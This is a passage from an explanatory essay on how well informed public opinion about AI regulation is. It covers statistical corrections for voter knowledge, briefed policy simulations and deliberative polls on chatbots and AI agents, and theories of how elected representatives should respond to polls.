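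To test whether shortcuts make up for a lack of information, Bartels used surveys taken after the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, in which interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent was. He estimated how well-informed and poorly informed people of a given age, income, race and so on voted, then calculated how each respondent would probably have voted with the top rating for information. On average, a person's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the informed estimate. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two. A later study extended the method to model turnout as well. It found that few votes changed, that those changes largely averaged out, and that knowledge mostly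 strengthened people's existing leanings.

In 1998, Althaus applied the method to policy questions using data from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. Poorly informed people also chose "no opinion" more often and answered more randomly, which gave well-informed groups disproportionate influence on the results. Informed people also tend to be better off, so Althaus treats uneven knowledge as a problem of political equality.

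Caplan's post *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* reports that, on economic issues, the projected informed public was more favourable to free markets and less favourable to government services, though also more willing to pay taxes. Developers might like this result, but it is weak support for the inference that an informed public would want less regulation of AI. Views on government services in 1992 are a poor guide to views on testing AI systems, and people who know more about politics do not necessarily know more about AI.

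A person can know a lot about politics and still be wrong about the one fact that bears on a policy. In an experiment reported in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave a random half of his respondents such a fact. For example, people told that the crime rate had fallen were less keen to build prisons than people who weren't told, and people told that foreign aid took less than 1% of the federal budget were less keen to cut it. The facts had the most effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, so even they had lacked relevant information.

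### A worked correction

Suppose a country has equal numbers of young and old people, and a pollster asks whether they support a new AI rule.

| Group | Share informed | Support among the informed | Support among the rest | Support in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| Old | 20% | 60% | 50% | 52% |

The ordinary poll result is the average of the last column, (76% + 52%) ÷ 2 = 64%.

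A tempting shortcut is to count only the informed. For every 100 young and 100 old people, 60 young and 20 old people are informed, and their support is:

(60 × 80% + 20 × 60%) ÷ 80 = 75%

This is too high, because three-quarters of the informed are young and young people like the rule more whatever they know. To correct for that, the researcher gives every young person the informed young figure and every old person the informed old figure:

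(80% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 70%

Knowledge adds ten points within each group, but the uncorrected gap between informed and uninformed people is 18 points (75% against 57%). The 18-point gap overstates the effect of knowledge because it is partly due to age.

The corrected figure is also less certain than the original. In a poll of 1,000 people, the estimate for informed old people would come from only 100 respondents. The margin of error would be about three points for the raw 64% but more than five for the corrected 70%.

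### Whether the informed differ only in what they know

The correction works only if informed and uninformed people of the same age would hold the same views once they knew the same things. In the example, the ten-point gap might exist because people who already supported the rule were more interested in reading about it. If that explained the whole gap, teaching everyone would leave support at 64%. If it explained half, support would rise to 67%. The survey results would be the same whether it explained all, half or none of the gap.

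Researchers try to deal with this by comparing people who are as alike as possible, and Althaus adjusted for a long list of characteristics. Caplan reports that the political scientist Robert Erikson still wasn't convinced by the results. People who follow politics closely may differ from other people in ways that no standard survey records, such as how much they trust institutions or enjoy an argument.

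The assumption is harder to defend for AI. Many of the best-informed people work for AI companies, and a correction for age, education and income would treat an engineer who owns shares in her employer the same as a dentist of similar age, education and income. People who fear a catastrophe and people who are excited about AI also have reasons to study it. These influences bias the corrected figure in opposite directions, so an official can't assume that it is too high or too low.

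The researcher also has to choose a test of knowledge. An estimate of informed opinion based on Bryson Gillette's quiz would probably show a more cautious public than one based on Tully and colleagues' test.

### Briefing people before asking them

A policymaking simulation avoids much of this problem because it doesn't rely on people who chose to learn. Researchers brief a sample of ordinary people, show them arguments for and against a proposal, and then ask for a decision. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, ran a simulation on AI with 1,202 American adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was designed to take about 20 minutes.

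Respondents first read a briefing on what AI is, what it has improved and what has gone wrong with it. They also read that regulators can either act after a product causes harm or try to prevent the harm. According to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text to check that the briefings were accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available.

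The main proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone used them for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Respondents rated five arguments on each side. The table shows the share who found each convincing.

| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Acting before a problem appears slows innovation and raises prices | 60% |
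| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| A program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing law already makes companies liable | 62% |
| Insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
| Many programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

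Between 77% and 84% of people found the arguments for testing convincing, and 59–69% found the arguments against it convincing. At least 43% must have found both arguments in the first row convincing (83 + 60 − 100). Some were presumably weighing a real conflict, while others may have agreed with whatever they read. The gap was wider for "very convincing" ratings, which 33–47% gave to the arguments for testing and 19–25% gave to the arguments against.

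In the end 79% favoured the tests, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The proposal was rated above 5 by 70% of respondents, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured the tests but found them no better than tolerable. Government audits of programs already in use had 78% support, though respondents saw no separate arguments about audits.

Support for testing was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among people with a high school education or less. Independents, who had heard the least about AI, were less supportive (63%) than members of either party. Education and news exposure are only rough measures of knowledge, but these results don't fit the idea that people want tests because they know little about AI.

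### Comparing briefed and unbriefed answers

The Program for Public Consultation had run a similar simulation with 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. In 2026 it asked about many of the same policies in a national survey of 2,509 adults in February and in surveys of 19,564 adults in competitive states and congressional districts in May and June. The state and district questionnaire, in *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), gave respondents no briefing or arguments and described most proposals in a single sentence. The table combines results from the Program's March 2024 report, its 2025 results and *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

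| Proposal | 2024, briefed | 2025, briefed | 2026, national | 2026, range across states and districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 81% | 79% | 78% | 71–85% |
| Audits of programs in use | 77% | 78% | 74% | 58–77% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% | 82–91% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% | 77–88% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% | 69–84% |
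| Treaty on large-scale AI | 77% | Not asked | 77% | 70–84% |

Support for tests was nearly the same in the two briefed surveys, even though one sampled registered voters and the other all adults. It was also about the same when people answered a short question. If support were shallow, it should have been much lower among people who had been briefed.

This comparison is useful but rough. The surveys took place at different times, and AI was in the news throughout. The Program for Public Consultation also chose its 2026 questions because they had won majorities in both parties after a briefing, according to *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). This left out the policies most likely to reveal a disagreement between an ordinary poll and a briefed one, so the series can't show how often the two disagree.

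### Limits of the simulation

The Program never isolated the briefing's effect by randomly giving it to only part of a sample. Giving it to a random half of 1,202 people would have been enough to detect a change of about five points. Without that comparison, similar results could mean that informed people want the same things as less informed people, or that 20 minutes of reading changes very little.

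Researchers also choose the arguments, and expert review doesn't remove that influence. None of the five arguments against testing mentioned China or any other competitor, although the White House was arguing at the time that regulation would stop the United States from dominating AI. Sacks and other critics of the polls rely heavily on that argument. The comparison with drug testing appeared both in the description of the proposal and in an argument for it.

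The final question offered only "favour" and "oppose", which pushes undecided people to pick a side. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April 2025 offered a middle option but gave respondents no briefing. In that poll, 58% agreed that government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither, according to a list kept by Voice of the People, the Program's partner organisation.

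The survey used volunteers from online panels, as do many of the polls it is meant to improve on. The Program tried to remove careless and dishonest respondents, for example by asking whether they had won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. Such checks can't correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

The biggest limit in applying these results to frontier AI is that the 2025 proposals were mostly about decision-making programs and deepfakes. Respondents read that some experts feared AI could become uncontrollable and that others thought this exaggerated, but the only related proposal they voted on concerned autonomous weapons. Support for testing a loan program for bias does not show what chance of catastrophe a person would accept.

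The 2024 simulation came closer. Respondents read that more than half of surveyed experts saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that other experts called such fears unrealistic. They then considered a treaty under which people could always shut down large-scale AI programs and an international agency could inspect those programs. After one argument for the treaty and one against, 77% favoured it, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

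The 2026 figure for a treaty was also 77%, but the short question mentioned neither inspections nor a new agency. People may have supported a milder treaty, so the matching percentages don't prove that the briefing had no effect. Respondents in 2024 had no chance to question the experts or discuss the treaty with each other, as they would have in a deliberative poll.

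## What citizens conclude after deliberating on AI

In the late 1980s James Fishkin, now a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll, a survey in which people question experts and discuss an issue with each other before giving their final answers. He held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Deliberative polls are meant to measure considered opinion, the view a person holds after hearing balanced information and the arguments on each side. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run more than 150 of them, including several on AI.

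### How a deliberative poll works

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the population on a set of proposals.
2. People who agree to take part receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
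5. The participants answer the original survey again.
6. A control group answers both surveys but does nothing in between.

The control group matters because people may change their minds about AI between the surveys for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. The estimated effect of deliberating is then 10 − 4 = 6 points, and participants' support would probably have risen by the other four points anyway.

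Fishkin claims that participants' final answers show what the whole public would think under good conditions. Nobody can check this directly, because no country has put its entire population through the process. The claim depends on whether the sample resembles the public and whether the conditions are good. A control group can show that the event changed the people who attended, but it can't establish either of those assumptions.

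*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that changes of mind produced by deliberation deserve more respect than those produced by a campaign. Participants hear from people who disagree with them, and those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they themselves accept.

### Before and after a weekend on chatbots

The most detailed results on AI come from a forum that Meta commissioned. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about chatbots over a weekend in October 2023. They met by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who hadn't spoken and intervened when someone was rude. A control group of 1,108 people only answered the surveys.

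The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each view before and after deliberating. It leaves out the control group, so the changes include any that would have happened without deliberation.

| View | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
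| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Chatbots should use data such as online activity to personalise answers | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| The same, with the user's permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |
| Chatbots should tell users that they are bots with every answer | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |

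In all four countries, people thought slightly better of AI after the weekend of deliberation but were less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling anyone. Among Americans, support for using past conversations was higher with safeguards than without them, and the gap grew from 24 points before the weekend to 44 points afterwards. It also widened in the other three countries.

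After deliberating, participants still wanted notices but preferred less frequent ones. Support for a notice with every answer fell sharply in three countries, while support for occasional reminders and a single notice at sign-up grew. The share of Americans who wanted some kind of notice rose slightly, from 91% to 94%.

Views on using people's online activity hardly changed. In every country, the change in the average rating was small enough to be due to chance, whether or not the proposal required permission. Chang and colleagues regard these unchanged views as considered too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

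On some questions, deliberation mainly helped people who had no opinion to form one. Before the weekend's discussion, 14% of Germans didn't know whether chatbots meant for information should prioritize predictable answers over edgy ones, but only 3% didn't know afterwards. Agreement rose from 63% to 75%, while disagreement stayed at about 10%. An ordinary poll would have shown the same majority view, but it would have been a poor guide to what Germans thought after deliberating.

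Participants came to view AI more favorably even as they learned about its flaws. The share of American participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. The share who had used a chatbot also rose, from 60% to 71%, which may partly explain their more favorable view.

### Agents, public services and a state law

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a later forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The forum involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum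 on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language. Both summaries describe the results without figures, so it is hard to know how widely participants shared these preferences.

Meta and the Stanford lab have also held forums on generative AI with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and on wearable AI devices with 550 people in the United States and India. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that a recurring theme in the forums on chatbots and agents is that people are open to many uses as long as they are properly informed.

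A Norwegian team led by Sveinung Arnesen ran a deliberative poll on AI in public services. Participants considered its use in decisions about relocating refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and granting parole. They became more supportive of these uses overall after learning more about them, according to the abstract on the *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law.

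This study is some of the best evidence for the knowledge-deficit model because it had a control group, rather than just comparing people who already knew different amounts. But it doesn't separate the effects of the information and the discussion. It also covered only three specific uses of AI, and someone who thinks an algorithm could help place refugees may still object to a company building a system that nobody can control.

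The poll closest to current American legislation was Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing, but does not cover generative AI.

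With groups of this size, only fairly large differences are detectable. On a question that splits people evenly, the final answers of the two national groups would have to differ by about nine percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and those of the two Colorado groups by about 18. Comparing how much each person's answers changed can detect smaller effects.

The poll was at least well timed. The state passed the law in 2024, but Birkeland (2026) reported in *AI policy group makes recommendations* that a policy group was still recommending how to implement it in March 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the law, said his priorities included giving consumers an "opportunity to correct". Poll participants had discussed consumer rights five months earlier, so their considered views could still have helped settle the details.

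### A Swiss citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly usually involves fewer people for longer, and its members write their own proposals. One on AI met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 people answered a survey and 177 volunteered for the assembly. A weighted lottery then chose 40 of the volunteers.

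The participants spent the first day learning about AI. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, support for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. Like the participants in Meta's forum, they saw great potential in AI and wanted rules for it. They also wanted everyone to remain free not to use it. They did not answer a second survey, so it isn't clear how much the four days changed their minds.

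In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its general message, the assembly asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but none of the five issues was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The participants may have considered that danger less urgent than jobs or cybercrime. They may also have thought that a Swiss federal office could do more about labels than about companies in California.

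### The missing poll on catastrophic risk

None of these projects seems to have asked a representative sample to judge catastrophic risk or a pause in frontier development. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its AI work, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, has no titles that mention either subject. The Harvard event in March 2026 covered existential risk, but it was not a deliberative poll because it had a self-selected audience and one main speaker.

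Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* concluded that a pause would be ideal until developers could change how AI is designed, but called it unrealistic because important projects already rely on AI. In Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, apparently a discussion from the same inquiry, one member said that even a risk of 2% or 5% would be unacceptable. Officials need judgements like this one, but the inquiry doesn't appear to have used a random sample, so its members' views may be unusual.

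*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are especially suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear. This requires people to think about values, and they can take their time because they don't have to diagnose a technical emergency. The argument fits Christiano's view that citizens should choose aims and trade-offs.

A deliberative poll could let participants question researchers on both sides, then ask them about the trade-offs from Noetel's Australian survey. An official could then compare the highest risk participants would accept with the risk estimate she finds most credible.

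The results on chatbots and agents are a poor guide to what such a poll would find. Participants accepted riskier uses once they had safeguards they could check themselves, such as an agent asking before it makes a payment. They couldn't check whether a company can control a system more capable than its engineers. If the experts on the panel admitted that they couldn't guarantee this control, participants might refuse the risk, or they might decide that the benefits were worth it.

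### Agendas and sponsors

Participants in a deliberative poll can reject a proposal, but they usually can't put an alternative to a vote. Meta's forum asked whether chatbots should use people's past conversations, and its proposals were based on the assumption that companies would go on offering chatbots. Meta describes the questions in the forum on agents as "product and policy decisions", and companies that sell agents have little reason to ask whether anyone should build them.

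Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech driven deliberative projects* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects. Sponsorship can damage a project's credibility even if the organisers are scrupulously fair. In the Swiss survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies and barely 2% for social media companies such as Meta.

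To guard against a biased sponsor, Fishkin's method has outsiders check the briefing, uses experts who disagree with each other, and lets participants write the questions. The reviewers for the forum on agents included the Center for Democracy and Technology (a civil-liberties group) and academics from two Indian institutions. Some results were also inconvenient for Meta, since participants turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling users.

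These protections make it harder to slant a question, but they can't add a question the sponsor didn't want to ask. The Swiss organisers dealt with this by letting participants choose the issues, but that left no fixed list of proposals on which to compare opinions before and after deliberation. A legislature that wanted both could let one assembly write the proposals and then put them to a larger deliberative poll.

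### Who turns up

The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its volunteer online panels for Meta's forum. Around a third were interested in taking part, and fewer than one in ten did. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender, education and, in the United States, race, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from others in ways these weights don't capture. Of the American participants, 60% had already used ChatGPT or something similar. A few months later, the Pew Research Center found that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

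This probably distorts the levels of support more than the direction of change. Chang and colleagues found that people who had not used chatbots were generally more cautious, but their views shifted in the same direction as users' views. If the forum had too many users, the public's considered opinion is probably somewhat stricter than the table shows.

Fishkin's lab responds to worries about who attends by comparing participants' starting opinions with those of the control group. That comparison can't settle the matter here because the controls had also said they were interested. Comparing participants with the roughly 10,900 people who were not interested would have been more informative. The controls were also more likely to complete the final survey: 74% did, compared with 39% of the people invited to deliberate. In a study Serban describes in *Deliberating AI in India*, only 271 of the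 570 people in the two groups completed the final survey.

The Swiss assembly shows how far a lottery can correct for differences in who volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 38% of the final group. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the final group. The organisers could adjust for education and politics because they had asked about both, but they couldn't adjust for how much people enjoy a debate, which they hadn't asked about.

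### Lafont's objection and Fishkin's replies

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises an objection that would apply even to a perfectly representative sample. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that deliberation is supposed to change participants' minds, so the better it works, the less their final opinions resemble those of people who did not take part. A government that simply follows the participants therefore expects what Lafont calls blind deference from other citizens, who must obey conclusions they have not reached themselves, on the word of people they did not choose and cannot vote out.

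A citizen who didn't take part can't know whether she would have ended up with the majority. After Meta's forum, 52% of the American participants opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without telling users, but 34% still favoured it.

Fishkin has long described a deliberative poll's conclusions as having "recommending force", which leaves the decision with elected officials. Officials have to rely on some idea of what the public wants, and he thinks the considered views of a representative sample are better than answers people make up on the spot. This is a good reply if officials treat the result as advice, but not if they use it to silence people who disagree, for example by telling worried voters that a properly informed public has already accepted AI agents.

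He would also like many more people to deliberate. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes his earlier proposal with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. The plan would probably require legislation, but software that moderates online groups could make something like it more realistic.

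Chatbots might offer an even cheaper substitute for part of the deliberative process. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, and their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of the original participants. People who talked to the chatbot about travel instead showed no such pattern. But the original polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chatbot conversations did not narrow it. A chatbot may be able to supply much of the information, but bringing the parties closer together seems to depend on meeting people from the other side. Citizens who distrust AI companies might also object to having those companies' products guide their thinking about AI policy.

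Lafont would keep these exercises. She thinks citizens can use them to challenge a government's decision or to alert the public to a neglected issue. In that role, the participants' reasons matter more than how many of them held each view, because people who were not there can judge the reasons for themselves.

After a three-month panel that discussed AI among other subjects, about 150 randomly selected citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. Others could contribute through more than 500 local events and an online platform, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

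## How elected representatives should respond to weakly informed opinion

No law requires elected officials to follow a citizens' panel or a poll. Suppose a member of Congress must vote on a bill requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. She knows that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported such standards, but she suspects that few of them could say what a good standard would contain. Political theorists were debating what representatives owe the public in such cases long before opinion polls existed.

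### Delegates and trustees

A delegate votes as her constituents wish, which looks easy when Quinnipiac finds 86% support. The poll was national, but support in her district could be 35 points lower and still be a majority.

The harder problem for a delegate is that she votes on whole bills. In mid-September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would put AI firms under a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Most people want something like the safety rules but oppose overriding state laws. A delegate can't learn from Quinnipiac's question whether her constituents would accept the override to get the safety rules.

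In 1774, Edmund Burke told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that a representative owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". His main reason was that members of Parliament decide after a debate, while voters who issue instructions have decided before hearing it. Poll respondents also give their opinions before hearing the debate. Burke still thought that constituents' wishes should have great weight. In 1780 he withdrew from the Bristol election when he saw that he would lose, partly because he had supported freer trade with Ireland against the wishes of local merchants.

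A representative who acts as Burke recommended is called a trustee, and she can justify overruling voters only if she has studied the issue more than they have. If she has only read a summary of the bill and met one lobbyist, her opinion is not much better informed than theirs. Many Americans doubt that government has enough knowledge. In a 2023 survey, 63% said that regulators don't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them effectively (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*). A trustee also has to be independent of donors. If she opposes the bill because Leading the Future might otherwise fund her opponent, she is acting as a delegate for the donors.

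### Pitkin's duty to explain

Hanna Pitkin tried to keep what was right in both views. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), she argued that a representative must use her own judgement in her constituents' interests, but should not be persistently at odds with their wishes without a good explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin ultimately recommended judging representatives by their reasons for disobeying constituents.

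A legislator who opposes an AI bill her constituents want would do better to explain what they would lose if it passed than to say they don't understand AI. She could tell them that the bill lets the largest developers write the standards, which would burden smaller competitors without catching dangerous models, and that she will support a version in which a public agency writes them. She would then be accepting their goal and disagreeing only about how to reach it.

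A legislator will find it much harder to justify overruling her constituents' goal. If she tells them that they would be better off with faster development and more danger, she is claiming to know their interests better than they do. According to the encyclopedia, Pitkin never adequately explained how to identify people's objective interests. Acceptable risk is largely a question of values, so the legislator can't rely on an expert finding to identify those interests, though she can try to persuade constituents that they are too cautious.

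### Voters at the next election

The legislator could also act on what she expects voters to want at the next election. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this anticipatory representation, and distinguishes it from the traditional "promissory" kind, in which voters hold a politician to what she promised. An anticipatory representative tries to please the voters of 2028, so she treats the 86% in today's poll as evidence of what they will want.

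She can also change what those voters will think by talking to them in the meantime. Mansbridge would therefore judge this kind of representation partly by the quality of the discussion. A legislator who explains what standards would cost helps voters judge her, but one who invents a figure for job losses manipulates them. The theorist Lisa Disch (2011) thinks that politicians always help form the preferences they respond to, and that scholars expect too much when they look for a public opinion untouched by politics. On her view, campaigners' influence on the 86% would not be enough to discredit it.

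V. O. Key's *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) gives the best-known account of why politicians try to anticipate public reactions. According to McCuan's *A Review of Public Opinion & Knowledge Processing About Politics* (2010), Key defined public opinion as the opinions of private citizens that a government finds it prudent to heed. This includes latent opinion, a tendency to react in a certain way that shows only when an event triggers it. Wiebe (1957) had already used the term "latent opinion" in an article on "rebound", his name for the public's power over decisions that nobody puts to a vote.

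In 1963, President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls at the time showed no such depth of feeling. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), John Zaller says Kennedy may well have been right. Zaller also concedes that politicians follow latent opinion more often than he had allowed in his influential 1992 book, which described opinion as flowing mostly from leaders to the public.

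If Key and Zaller are right, a respondent's ignorance today matters less than what that person will know after something goes wrong. Suppose the legislator votes against the safety bill, and a year later an AI system shuts down hospitals in three states. Voters will know that patients died, and her opponent will run advertisements about her vote. They can blame her without learning how the system worked.

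Some invented numbers show how this might affect her decision. Voting against the bill gains her 2 points at the next election, because an industry-funded group leaves her alone. If a serious accident happens first, she loses 15 points for having opposed the rules. Let q be the chance of an accident before the election. Voting against the bill helps her only if:

15 × q < 2, so q must be below about 13%

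Suppose a legislator puts the chance of a serious accident at 4% a year. If she is a House member who faces voters in two years, the chance of an accident before then (q) is about 8%, and she should vote against the bill. If she is a newly elected senator with six years to go, q is about 22%, and she should vote for it. The danger and the public are the same in both cases, but an accident has more time to happen before the senator faces voters.

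A politician who reasons like this has no incentive to prevent an accident that would happen after she retires, or a catastrophe that no voters would survive. She also has little reason to care whether the rules work, since supporting a useless bill may protect her from blame just as well as supporting an effective one. Latent opinion is most useful as a check on politicians when the likely accidents would happen fairly soon, be survivable and be easy to trace to a decision.

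A legislator can also easily misjudge how the public will react, because polls may not reveal it. Fear of one public reaction can lead a politician to provoke another. Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, escalated the war in Vietnam, and it became so unpopular that he didn't run again in 1968. Voters might punish the legislator for an accident or for rules that they think sent an industry abroad. Even a real incident may not produce the reaction she fears, since polls showed no large jump in worry about the pace of AI after the attack on Hugging Face.

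Most legislators may not calculate in this way. Matsusaka (2024) finds that legislators' own ideology appears to drive their votes much more than worry about re-election does. Voters still have some influence, because elections usually select candidates who share the district's ideology. Mansbridge calls such representatives "gyroscopic" because they act on their own beliefs. Choosing candidates by ideology works less well for AI, because knowing that a politician is conservative doesn't tell voters much about her view of AI rules. In Utah in 2026, a Republican White House helped stop a Republican legislator's AI safety bill, which it called "unfixable". The legislator, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Too many things decide a primary for the result to show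 what voters thought of his bill, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

### Whether voters can hold anyone to account

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or a social group and then adopt its positions. If so, support for safety standards could fall quickly once one party's leaders turned against them. Gabriel Lenz found, according to Zaller, that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. Republicans and Democrats still mostly agree about regulating AI, so the 86% can't simply reflect one party's position. But a legislator can't assume that people who support standards in a poll will vote against her for opposing them.

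Achen and Bartels also argue that voters punish leaders for events outside their control. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in 1916. They estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about three percentage points that November. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall disputed this in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They examined every recorded fatal shark attack in American history, found little evidence of any effect, and showed that the New Jersey result depended on how researchers analysed the data.

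*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) raises a better-supported worry. It found that voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Testing an AI model before release is also preparation, and voters are unlikely to reward politicians for requiring it because they never see the accidents it prevents.

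The legislator's calculation would change if voters punished every incumbent after an accident, taking 12 points from those who had supported the rules and 15 from those who had opposed them. Her vote would then affect only 3 points of her loss, and opposing the bill would help her electorally unless the chance of an accident was above 67% (2 ÷ 3). The House member and the senator would both vote against it. Voters can only discipline politicians over AI if they can tell who did what, so recorded votes and public investigations after an accident matter more than how well people understand the technology.

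### The influence of money

Other sceptics think ordinary opinion hardly affects policy, whatever voters know. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They compared the preferences of people with middle incomes, people richer than 90% of the population, and organised interest groups. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, those of average citizens had almost no detectable effect on policy.

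Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it difficult to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that the two groups agreed about 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the rich got their way in 53% of cases and the middle class in 47%, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. Gilens answered that people who get what they want only because richer people also want it have "democracy by coincidence", and nothing protects them when interests diverge. His reply is fair, but the evidence that affluent citizens dominate is weaker than its fame suggests. The dispute is much less about the influence of organised groups.

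Advocates of AI rules tend to be more hopeful. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for such rules, argues that public support often precedes political action, and cites marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. However, Americans have supported term limits for Congress for decades and still don't have them.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. Senators later tied the provision to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On 1 July they voted 99–1 to remove it.

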